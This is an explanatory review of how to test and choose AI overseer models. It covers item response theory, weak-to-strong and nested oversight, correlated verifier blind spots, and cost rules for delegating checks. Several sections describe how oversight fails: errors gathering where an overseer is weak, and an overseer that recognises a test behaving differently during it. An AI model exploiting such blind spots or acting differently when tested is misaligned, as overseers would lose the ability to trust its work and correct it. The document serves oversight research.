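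Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They point out that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, although an overseer matters most when the solver is wrong. Their own measure counts shared wrong answers and adjusts for some wrong options being unusually tempting. On average, pairs of models still shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

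The excess was about half as large among pairs of models whose writing shared the least structure as among pairs whose writing shared the most. Tieman and Markou measured shared structure by how much better a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately, after accounting for which characters the answers used. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. A supervisor could use a test like this to choose an overseer, though the researchers haven't yet shown that doing so improves oversight. They also adjusted for capability, so their results don't show whether the trend Goel and colleagues found has continued.

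Faulty answer keys may account for some of that trend. If two perfect models took a test in which 2% of the keys were wrong, both would appear to be 98% accurate and to make identical mistakes, so κ would be 1. Since these false errors make up a larger share of measured errors as models improve, measured similarity could rise even if real mistakes did not become more alike. None of these results distinguishes between the two explanations, but auditing the questions that strong models fail together would help.

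### What a solving score can predict

A low solving score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't solve a kind of problem is likely to reject correct answers when it tries to solve the problem itself, or to accept nearly every step of a proof it can't follow. A high score makes these failures less likely, but it doesn't show how subtle the overseen model's errors will be, whether they will be contradictions or omissions, or whether the overseer would make the same errors.

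The strong correlations between solving and checking also compare models' average scores, so they don't establish that a particular model will catch errors in the problems it can solve. If an overseer fails some easy items, it is reasonable to suspect that it will also miss errors in similar work, but that needs testing directly.

Even a good checking score may not carry over to harder work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older test. It scored only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*, which uses harder problems and solutions from stronger models. A supervisor therefore needs to test an overseer on errors from models as capable as the one it will oversee, and to record which errors it catches as well as how many.

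## How can an overseer's own ability be tested item by item?

A supervisor can test an overseer by giving it work whose errors are known and scoring each verdict as right or wrong. Item response theory can then estimate the overseer's ability, and person-fit statistics can show whether it makes mistakes on items that an overseer of that ability would be expected to get right. Researchers have tried most parts of this test separately, but the studies below did not combine them, so the full design is a proposal.

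### Ratings without an answer key

Many model judges give ratings, such as 1 to 5 for the clarity of a summary, and often there is no correct rating to compare them with. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, analysed ratings from seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the graded response model, a version of IRT for ordered ratings. It assumes that a judge forms an impression of a text, equal to the text's true quality (θ) plus random noise. The judge gives a rating of at least k if the impression passes a threshold, βₖ:

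P(rating ≥ k) = σ(α(θ − βₖ))

Here θ is the text's quality, not the judge's ability, and a larger discrimination, α, means less noise. If θ is 1, α is 2, and the thresholds for ratings of 3 and 4 are 0 and 1, the text has an 88% chance of getting at least 3 and a 50% chance of at least 4, so it has a 38% chance of getting exactly 3.

Choi and colleagues gave each judge the same texts or images with four versions of the instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Each version had its own α and thresholds, but the quality of each text stayed the same, so they could see how much the wording alone affected the ratings. No judge was acceptably consistent on all 20 rating criteria. More detailed instructions often helped. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning helped some judges further, but it made GPT-4o mini less consistent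 on all five criteria in that experiment.

The judges' ratings of images had almost no correlation with people's ratings, even though estimation error made up at most a fifth of the variation in the judges' quality estimates. On text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5. A judge can therefore rate precisely while measuring something other than what people mean by quality.

### Do people and models find the same cases hard to judge?

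Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared eight people with 17 small open models. Both groups rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on four qualities. The researchers fitted a separate rating model to each group:

ln[P(c + 1) / P(c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

This gives the odds that a rater chooses c + 1 rather than c. The odds rise with the quality of the summary (θ) and fall with the strictness of the rater (ρ), the strictness of the criterion (δ) and the difficulty of that step on the scale (τ). The researchers called a case hard if the actual ratings were still far from the predicted ones.

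The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their measures of hardness correlated at only 0.15. When the researchers kept only the three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality and 0.09 for hardness. Models had more trouble than people judging whether a summary was faithful to the article, and less trouble judging whether it was coherent.

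This suggests that a supervisor can't assume models will easily notice the errors that people easily notice. The evidence is indirect because the hardness measure captures how unpredictable ratings are, not whether they are wrong. With so few human ratings of each case, noise alone would also lower the correlation.

### Reliability figures that describe the test

Some statistics seem to measure a judge's reliability without an answer key. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of them on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known.

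The KR-20 statistic measures whether answers that satisfy one line of a checklist tend to satisfy the others. It was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations, judges with Haiku's error rate of 4.7% had KR-20 values from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

The other two statistics are easy to mistake for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right. For the error-free verdicts, the dependability index was only 0.54 to 0.68. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which measures whether an answer would get the same result with a different sample of checklist lines, was 0.75 to 0.85.

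Zhu also criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on how much the texts vary. All seven of their judges fell below 0.7 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, but that may only be because nearly all the replies were understandable.

Comparing verdicts with an answer key shows how often a model makes each kind of error, which none of the three reliability figures would reveal. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, a difference a supervisor could act on.

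### Scoring each verdict

The closest precedent for an item-by-item test is *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* by Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026). They asked 17 small open models to sort students' science answers into five categories, such as correct or contradictory, and scored each decision against an expert's label. They then fitted a Rasch model to estimate each grader's ability (θ) and how difficult each answer was to grade (b). An extra term accounted for graders that were unusually good or bad at a particular question.

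Graders with similar overall scores differed in how quickly their accuracy fell as the answers became harder to grade. The ability estimates were very stable, with a correlation above 0.99 between random halves of the answers. The difficulty estimates were less stable, with a correlation of about 0.79 between halves of the graders. Person-fit depends on the difficulty estimates, so it would probably require calibration with more graders.

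### A proposed test

The following design is a proposal based on these methods. Each item is a piece of work that contains one known error or none. Ideally, every flawed item has a sound counterpart for the same task, and the overseer sees only one of them at a time. For *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) built 114 such pairs from code that describes computer hardware and gave them to 12 models.

An overseer needs separate scores for flawed and sound work. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the flawed designs, about half as many as Claude Haiku 5.5, but it rejected 58.8% of the sound ones, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. We can fit one Rasch model to the flawed items, where a pass means catching the error, and another to the sound items, where a pass means accepting the work. If we put both kinds on one scale, an overseer that was merely too strict could look jagged.

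A catch should count only if the overseer identifies the actual error. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41% of them.

A flawed item's difficulty is how hard its error is to notice, which may have little to do with how hard the task is. A proof that took years to find might contain the error 7 × 8 = 54, while a simple household budget might leave out a cost that few reviewers would think of.

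Test designers can't reliably judge this difficulty in advance. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and labelled each one subtle, clear or blatant. Among errors that did not involve mathematics, numbers or citations, the capable AI reviewers caught more of the "subtle" ones than the "clear" ones:

| Papers | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
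|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

The subtle errors included typing mistakes, which do little harm but are easy to see, and the clear ones included results that did not match the methods. A supervisor should therefore estimate each error's difficulty from how often a calibration cohort notices it. People should review the same items too, because they can catch errors that every model misses.

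The overseer should be tested with the instructions and tools it will use in practice. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code caught 28.8% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given detailed instructions with the same model and tools.

### Two overseers with equal accuracy

Suppose a test has 60 sound items and 60 flawed ones, and the flawed items contain 20 gross (easy to notice), 20 moderate and 20 subtle errors. Two overseers each catch 45 errors and accept 54 of the sound items, so both have a catch rate of 75%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and an accuracy of 82.5%. The Rasch model assigns them the same ability estimate for catching errors. Suppose it predicts that an overseer with this ability has a 95% chance of catching each gross error, 80% for each moderate one and 50% for each subtle one.

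| | Gross | Moderate | Subtle | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 19 | 16 | 10 | 45 |
| Overseer A | 19 | 16 | 10 | 45 |
| Overseer B | 14 | 14 | 17 | 45 |

The person-fit statistic lz is 0 for A and −4.6 for B. Correcting for the use of an estimated ability changes B's value to −5.9. B missed six gross errors. An overseer whose results fit the Rasch model would miss that many only about once in 3,000 tests.

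The difference matters when the errors in actual use are not split evenly. If 80% of them are gross, 15% moderate and 5% subtle, A will catch about 90% and B about 71%, assuming they perform as they did on the test. If 80% are subtle and 5% gross, A will catch about 57% and B about 82%. B's unusual pattern is therefore a reason to choose its tasks carefully and perhaps pair it with A, but not necessarily to reject it.

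Real overseers can be at least this uneven across types of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 errors in manuscripts. One of them, Pixtral-Large, caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any of the reversed trends. To call this a misfit, we would also need to know how easily other reviewers notice reversed trends.

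### Planted and natural errors

The simplest way to get known errors is to plant them, but planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 hardware designs. The 12 models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 verdicts (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). A planted bug typically changed one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs came from models trying to write correct code. The 504 verdicts on real bugs cover only 42 bugs, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap, but ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than planted ones.

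*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar result for scientific papers. Every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had planted.

Planted errors can still be hard to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert 713 errors that undermined papers' main claims, and tried to avoid wording that would give them away. The best model tested, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of the errors, even though it could suggest ten passages per paper.

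The mix of errors can also be unnatural even when each error looks natural. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 164 of 196 model-written programs for students' work. But about two thirds of the bugs in these programs were faulty conditions or boundary errors, a narrower range than students produce. A test built from these programs could measure little of an overseer's ability to catch other kinds of mistake.

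Using real errors is the best-supported remedy. Mahmud took 97 of the 114 faulty designs from real failures of code-writing models. But those models were from the Qwen2.5-Coder family, and stronger models may make subtler mistakes. It can also be hard to collect enough real errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) used 31 real errors to check a result from planted ones, and the estimated effect was too uncertain to rule out zero. A sensible compromise would be to use planted errors to cover many types and levels of difficulty, then check whether the catch rate is similar for a smaller set of real errors.

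### Wrong and missing answer keys

A few wrong labels can create an apparent blind spot. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found that in six of them the "faulty" design was sound and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 apparent misses. Three of them made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator. After the correction, nine of the 12 models missed none of that generator's bugs. With the original labels, a person-fit analysis might have flagged good overseers because of their correct answers.

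Direct evidence supports auditing the items that strong overseers fail. The corrected test had only one design that all 12 models failed, and they failed it because its specification did not match the reference solution.

Supposedly sound work can also contain errors. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code found mistakes in data that people had rated flawless. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counts it as a false alarm when a reviewer finds a genuine error that the researchers did not plant. Zubeldia and colleagues reduce this problem by examining each flag on an unaltered paper before counting it as false, but their method relies mainly on other models, and they did not check these false-alarm decisions against human judgement.

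People may be unable to write the answer key for work beyond human ability, but a program sometimes can. A supervisor could take a proof that a proof-checking program has accepted, change one step so that the program rejects it, and ask the overseer to review readable versions of both proofs. Mahmud's results support using simulations to label hardware designs if someone audits the labels. Extending the idea to advanced proofs is a proposal that goes beyond those results.

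This remedy works only where a program can check the work, which is where a supervisor least needs a model to check it. Elsewhere, the supervisor would have to test the overseer on the hardest work that has a trustworthy answer key and assume that the overseer's ability extends beyond that work, which is risky when capabilities are jagged.

### Could an overseer recognise the test?

An overseer that recognises a test might check more carefully than it does in its usual work. Odd wording could reveal the test, and so could an unusual error rate, for example if half the test items are flawed but only one in a hundred ordinary pieces of work is. A supervisor could mix test items into the overseer's usual work, in the same format and at a realistic rate. The supervisor could also compare the share of test errors the overseer catches with the share it caught of real errors discovered later.

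These precautions are reasonable, but the experiments on planted errors are weak evidence that they would work. *Beyond Imitation* asked people whether 50 planted contradictions read naturally, and the study of student programs asked people to identify the author. Both relied on human judgment, and a model may still recognize that an error was planted even if it looks natural to people.

Person-fit statistics might help detect that an overseer recognised some of the items, if it did unusually well on those. In the experiment on safety benchmarks, lz was much better at detecting changes on selected items than changes on every item. An overseer that recognised the entire test would therefore probably get a higher ability estimate and show an ordinary pattern of answers.

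## What happens to weak-to-strong oversight when ability is not one number?

Weak-to-strong oversight uses a less capable but trusted model to check a more capable one. Forecasts of its success often rate each model's ability with a single number. If abilities are uneven, such a forecast can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, because the outcome depends on whether the overseen model makes its errors in areas where the overseer is strong. No study covered here has tested this with full capability profiles, so the worked examples below use assumed catch rates.

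### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen model wins. They tested 14 language models on four such games and gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the overseen model's rating is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

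P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with general ability, g. They measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They expected each role's rating, E, to rise between two plateaus:

- E = E₁ if g is at or below g₁
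- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁, a model is too weak to play the game, so a small improvement makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. The slope α is the number of rating points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability. Both plateaus appeared in a simple counting game.

A trusted model may be too weak to oversee a very strong one directly. In nested oversight, it first oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the overseer of the next one, and so on. Suppose the final model is Δ points above the first overseer in general ability and D points above it within the game. With n equal steps, numbered from j = 0 to n − 1, the ratings at each step are:

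Gⱼ = j × m_G × Δ/n

Hⱼ = D − m_H × Δ + (j + 1) × m_H × Δ/n

Here m_G and m_H are the slopes for the overseer and the overseen model. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the separate chances:

P(success) = P(G₀, H₀) × P(G₁, H₁) × … × P(Gₙ₋₁, Hₙ₋₁)

For example, let both slopes be 1, Δ be 400 and D be 0. A single step has a 50% chance of success. With two steps, the overseer leads by 200 points at each step and has a 76% chance of success at each, or 58% overall. Three steps give 56% overall, so two is best. If the game favours the overseen model at equal general ability, one step is usually best.

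Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to predict how often nested oversight would succeed when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
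| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models spanned only 274 points of general ability, and the researchers did not run a nested chain. The newest models dated from early 2025, and they were prompted to play a role.

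### Elo is a Rasch model in other units

The Elo formula is the Rasch model with a different unit of ability. Since 10 equals e^2.303, we can convert both ratings by multiplying them by 2.303/400:

θ = 2.303G / 400 and b = 2.303H / 400

The overseer's chance of winning is then σ(θ − b), as in the Rasch model. The overseen model takes the place of a test item, and its rating, b, is the difficulty of overseeing it. One logit, the unit of the Rasch scale, is about 174 Elo points, so a 400-point gap is about 2.3 logits. *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) uses the same conversion for students answering questions.

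Elo assumes that a better overseer has a better chance against every opponent. Suppose overseer A wins 90% of its games against model X and 50% against model Y, while overseer B wins 50% against X and 90% against Y. With equal numbers of games in each pairing, Elo gives both overseers the same rating and predicts that each has a 70% chance of beating either model, which is wrong for all four pairings. If most of the games were against X, A would get the higher rating, and if most were against Y, B would.

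Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, Elo ratings depend on who plays whom. Elo can also mispredict results when players have a consistent order. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives the example of a player who narrowly loses to the best player but easily beats the third-best.

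These problems arise in practice. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites research on about 200 chess programs whose results did not fit Elo's statistical model well. One remedy is to give each player several ratings. *A Multivariate Elo-based Learner Model for Adaptive Educational Systems* (2019) does this for students, using questions labelled by concept.

Engels and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fitting separate curves for each game and role, so a model can rate as a good judge of debates and a poor reviewer of code. But each model still gets a single rating for each role in a game, and their own results suggest that this may be too simple. Judges with more general ability did better at debates on three sets of questions, but on a fourth set, ratings stayed mostly flat as general ability increased. Each set had only 20 questions, so the difference is only weak evidence.

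Other research states the single-ability assumption outright. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that two expert models should work through their disagreement together instead of debating. Weaker judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. The accompanying theory gives each model one capability number, κ, and assumes that accuracy always rises with it:

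Accuracy = f(κ), where f is an increasing function

If that were true on every test, two judges would always rank in the same order. But without help, GPT-4o mini scored 18.3% to Gemma-3-4B's 14.4% on 153 questions from one benchmark, and 11.4% to Gemma's 20.5% on 88 questions from another. Chance could explain the reversal in samples this small. The experimental comparison of the two methods doesn't depend on the assumption, but one of the theorems does. That theorem implies that consulting other models is guaranteed to help a judge only if one of them is more capable than the judge. If abilities are uneven, a judge could also learn from a model that is less capable overall but stronger in the relevant domain.

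### Replacing the rating with a profile

Suppose an overseer catches 98% of errors in calculations and 40% of errors in reading diagrams. Its overall catch rate is the average of the two, weighted by the share of errors in each domain:

Catch rate = (share in calculations × 0.98) + (share in diagrams × 0.40)

The overseer catches 69% of the errors if they are spread evenly, but 46% if 90% of them are in diagrams. Out of 1,000 errors, it would miss 310 in the first case and 542 in the second.

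We can express the same rates in Elo points by treating each catch as a win. The overseer leads by about 680 points in calculations and trails by about 70 in diagrams. When the errors are split evenly between the two domains, it seems to lead by about 140 points overall. When 90% of the errors are in diagrams, it seems to trail by about 30, although neither model's ability in either domain has changed.

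A supervisor who knew the catch rates in both domains could predict the result for any mixture of errors, as long as those rates stayed the same.

### How errors gather where the overseer is weak

The mix of errors may change once people use the overseer's verdicts to choose or train models. Suppose a developer compares two models on 1,000 pieces of work and keeps the one with fewer flagged errors. The overseer has the catch rates above and raises no false alarms.

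| | Total errors | Share in diagrams | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100 | 50% | 69 | 31 |
| Model Y | 140 | 90% | 64 | 76 |

The developer would choose Y, even though it makes 40% more errors and the overseer misses more than twice as many. This can happen without either model trying to deceive anyone, because choosing by the number of flags favours models whose errors the overseer can't detect.

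Training can have a similar effect. If the developer corrected every flagged error in Model X and nothing else changed, 1 error would remain in calculations and 30 in diagrams, so about 97% of the remaining errors would be in the overseer's weak domain. Training that directly rewards a model for passing the check could shift errors even further toward diagrams, because a mistake there usually wouldn't reduce the model's reward.

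Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) simulated this kind of corrective training in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*. A simple program sorted inputs into ten categories, and a verifier accepted every answer in one fixed region, right or wrong. After eight rounds of training on the errors the verifier rejected, the share of wrong answers that reached users had fallen from 33% to 25% and levelled off. With a perfect verifier, that share was zero. Some levelling-off was almost inevitable because the program was never corrected in the blind region. The fall to 25% is more informative because it means that learning elsewhere also fixed some errors the verifier couldn't detect.

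The researchers could not confirm this with real language models. When they trained small models on corrections to rejected answers, the models got worse. But they found that a fixed overseer, GPT-4o mini, missed more errors as the overseen model became more capable. On school mathematics problems, its miss rate rose from 12% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, then stayed roughly level. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong solvers make subtler mistakes. Neither result breaks down the errors by domain, so it remains an inference that errors gather in a weak domain.

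Some older evidence suggests that training can move errors in this way. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found that when training goals conflicted, some of a stronger model's errors shifted to areas its weaker supervisor did not know. This shift grew as the gap in ability widened, and an intermediate supervisor helped only partly.

### When a weaker overseer is the better choice

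Unevenness can also help. Suppose a second overseer catches 45% of errors in calculations and 85% in diagrams. If errors are split evenly between the two, it catches 65%, slightly fewer than the first overseer's 69%. If 90% of the errors are in diagrams, the second overseer catches 81% and the first 46%, so the generally weaker overseer is a much better choice.

Research on training gives this idea some support. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a set-up in which a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from the labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. The students started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, which was 4.1 percentage points below the supervisors, because the supervisors had already trained on the tasks. Learning from the supervisors'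 labels raised the students' accuracy by 7.4 points, putting them ahead of the supervisors.

Student models gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy. Having different strengths therefore seems to help, though less than the first correlation suggests. The experiment measured what students learned from labels and did not measure how many errors an overseer caught.

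An overseer's advantage may also be temporary. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a language model answered questions better than either did alone. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they could and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy becomes less useful as models get better at the questions people can answer. A weaker AI overseer could lose its advantage in the same way, so a supervisor would need to retest the overseer in its strong domain whenever the overseen model changed.

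Overseers with different weaknesses can catch errors that the others miss. Suppose one catches 98% of calculation errors and 40% of diagram errors, and another catches 40% of calculation errors and 98% of diagram errors. If the supervisor investigates whenever either raises a flag, and their misses within each domain are independent, both miss an error with probability 0.02 × 0.60, or 1.2%, so the pair catches 98.8% of errors in each domain. Two overseers that each catch 40% of diagram errors would together catch 64% if their misses were independent, and only 40% if they missed the same ones.

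Using both overseers on everything also increases false alarms. If each independently flags 10% of correct work, together they flag 19%. If the supervisor can tell which domain the work belongs to, sending it only to the overseer that is strong there may be better. That catches 98% of errors and keeps the false-alarm rate at 10%.

In practice, overseers share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges provided only as much evidence as about 2.2 independent judges, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the figure at 3.5 for a panel of ten. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 judge set-ups were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but together they still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a judge from a new model family helped more than rewording the instructions.

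### Following a gap through several rounds

Nested oversight could fill a gap in the first overseer's abilities or pass it on. If the first overseer doesn't notice that the next model misreads diagrams, that model becomes the second overseer and still misreads them. It may then overlook the same weakness in the third model.

Suppose the first overseen model makes 100 errors, half in calculations and half in diagrams. In each round, training corrects every error the overseer catches, and the next model inherits the rest but makes no new errors. The table compares a forecast based on the average catch rate of 69% with three possible outcomes for an overseer that starts with rates of 98% and 40%.

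| Errors left | Forecast from the average | Gap stays the same | Gap closes | Same errors missed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| After round 2 | 9.6 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 31 |
| After round 3 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 31 |

In the third column, each new overseer has a fresh 40% chance of catching each remaining diagram error. After three rounds, more than three times as many errors remain as predicted from the average. In the fourth column, later overseers are more capable, so the catch rate for diagrams rises to 70% in the second round and 90% in the third, and fewer errors remain than predicted. In the last column, each overseer inherits the same blind spots, so the later rounds catch no more errors. The results in all three columns are identical after the first round.

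Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a general formula for repeated checks. If α is the chance that a check misses a particular error, the share of errors that survive k checks is:

Share surviving = average of αᵏ over all errors

When some errors are harder to catch than others, the share that survives k checks is larger than the average miss rate raised to the power k. In our example, three checks leave (0.02³ + 0.60³) / 2, or 10.8% of errors, whereas the average miss rate of 31% would give 0.31³, or 3.0%. The first check removes most of the easy errors, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly hard ones. Han also calculates a case in which half of all answers are wrong, each check misses 30% of errors on average, and verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are still wrong, about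 20 times as many as independent checks would leave. If the checks can never catch certain errors, adding more checks can't bring the failure rate to zero.

Han's formula describes repeated checks of the same answer, so it applies to nested oversight only to the extent that new overseers inherit the gaps of earlier ones. Engels and colleagues studied each step separately and acknowledge that links between the steps could make errors accumulate or shrink.

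Such links don't always reduce the chance that a whole chain succeeds. Suppose three successive models each have one serious fault, and oversight succeeds only if it catches all three. If each fault is equally likely to be in calculations or diagrams, independently of the others, the chance of success is 0.69³, or 33%. If all three faults must be in the same domain, the average chance rises to 50%, but it is 94% for calculations and 6% for diagrams, so the higher average doesn't help someone whose work consists of diagrams.

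Stopping gaps from being inherited down the chain requires a check that doesn't share them. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, using four verifiers with independent blind regions cut the final error rate from 25% to 14%. Having a perfect checker audit a random 40% of items cut it only to 22%, because most of the audits were in areas where the verifier already worked well. Using a capability profile to focus audits on the overseer's weak domains could make them more efficient, though the researchers did not test this.

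The audits also need answers that don't come from the overseer. When Rajput and colleagues trained a real language model, the error rate of the delivered answers was about 3% in every round according to the overseer's verdicts, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Before letting a new overseer in a nested chain oversee anything else, a supervisor should therefore test it in the previous overseer's weak domains, using items checked by people, a program or an unrelated model.

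## How should a capability profile decide which checks to delegate?

A supervisor should delegate a kind of check when the errors the overseer would miss cost less than having a person check. A capability profile lets the supervisor compare these costs separately for each domain. The rule below is ordinary cost arithmetic, but applying it to overseers is a proposal because the studies in this section tested only parts of the reasoning and not the whole procedure.

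### The basic rule

Suppose a share p of the work contains an error, the overseer misses a share m of those errors, and each missed error costs L. Delegation then costs an average of p × m × L per piece of work. If a human check costs c and catches every error, the supervisor should delegate when:

p × m × L < c

The highest acceptable miss rate is therefore c / (p × L).

For example, a company uses a model to write changes to its software. One change in 20 contains a bug, each missed bug costs $10,000, and a human review costs $50. The limit is 50 / (0.05 × 10,000), or 0.10, so the company should delegate only if the overseer misses fewer than 10% of the bugs.

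Suppose that 80% of the changes affect web pages and 20% affect the database. The overseer misses 2% of the web page bugs and 15% of the database bugs. If bugs are equally common in both kinds of change, its average miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15%, or 4.6%. A supervisor who saw only this average would delegate everything, but one with the profile would delegate the web page checks and keep human reviews for the database.

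| Cost per 1,000 changes | Web pages | Database | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| The overseer reviews everything | $8,000 | $15,000 | $23,000 |
| The overseer reviews web pages, people review the database | $8,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |

Most of the saving here comes from delegating at all, and using the profile saves another $5,000. Relying on the average miss rate can also make a supervisor too cautious. If 80% of the changes affected the database, the average miss rate would be 0.124 and the supervisor would delegate nothing, at a cost of $50,000. Delegating only the web page checks would cost $42,000.

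The limit can differ between domains. If only 2% of database changes contained a bug, the limit would be 0.25 and the overseer would be good enough. If each database bug cost $100,000 and 5% of changes had one, the limit would be 0.01. A supervisor therefore needs to know the error rate and the cost of an error in each domain, as well as the overseer's miss rate.

When p × L is less than c, the limit is above 1, so even an overseer that missed every error would meet it. This only means that human review costs more than the errors it would prevent.

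### Human misses and false alarms

People miss errors too, overseers cost money to run, and someone has to follow up false alarms. Suppose a person reviews every change the overseer flags. Let h be the share of errors that people miss, k the overseer's cost per change and s the share of changes it flags. The supervisor should delegate when:

k + p × m × (1 − h) × L < c × (1 − s)

The left side is the overseer's cost plus the cost of the errors it misses that a person would have caught. The right side is the cost of the human reviews that delegation avoids. If people miss 5% of bugs, the overseer costs $1 per change, and its false-alarm rate is 10%, the highest acceptable miss rate falls from 10% to about 8.8%.

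This formula assumes that people are as likely to catch a bug the overseer misses as one it catches. Delegation does less harm than the formula implies if people and the overseer tend to overlook the same bugs, since human review wouldn't have caught those bugs anyway, and more harm if people easily notice what the overseer misses. A test of an overseer should therefore record which bugs people catch.

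False alarms can matter more than a small difference in miss rates. In Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 missed fewer flawed designs than Claude Haiku 5.5 but rejected far more sound ones. If we apply their rates from that test to the costs in our example and assume that human reviewers catch every flaw, GPT-4.1 would save about $10 per change and Haiku about $28.

The formula also leaves out the option of not using the work. If a proof or program is too hard for people to check, h is close to 1 and human review is nearly useless, so delegation looks better by comparison. But the expected harm from the remaining errors may still outweigh the value of the work.

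### How many test errors does a domain need?

A supervisor has to estimate the miss rate from a test. An overseer with a miss rate of m catches all n test errors with probability (1 − m)ⁿ, if its misses are independent. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for m gives approximately:

Upper bound = 3 / n

This is a 95% upper bound because an overseer with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching every test error. Catching all of about 30 test errors therefore supports a miss-rate limit of 0.10, and catching all of about 300 supports a limit of 0.01.

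Requiring a perfect score will exclude many good overseers. An overseer that misses 2% of errors has only a 55% chance of catching all 30 errors in a test. A longer test that allows a few misses protects equally well against bad overseers and excludes fewer good ones.

| Misses allowed | Test errors needed for a limit of 0.10 | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
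| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |

The cost rule depends on the expected miss rate, not on an upper bound. A supervisor who initially considered every miss rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 9% after the model caught all nine test errors, and could already delegate. Using the upper bound is more cautious, which seems sensible when the initial assumption is a guess and thousands of later reviews depend on the result.

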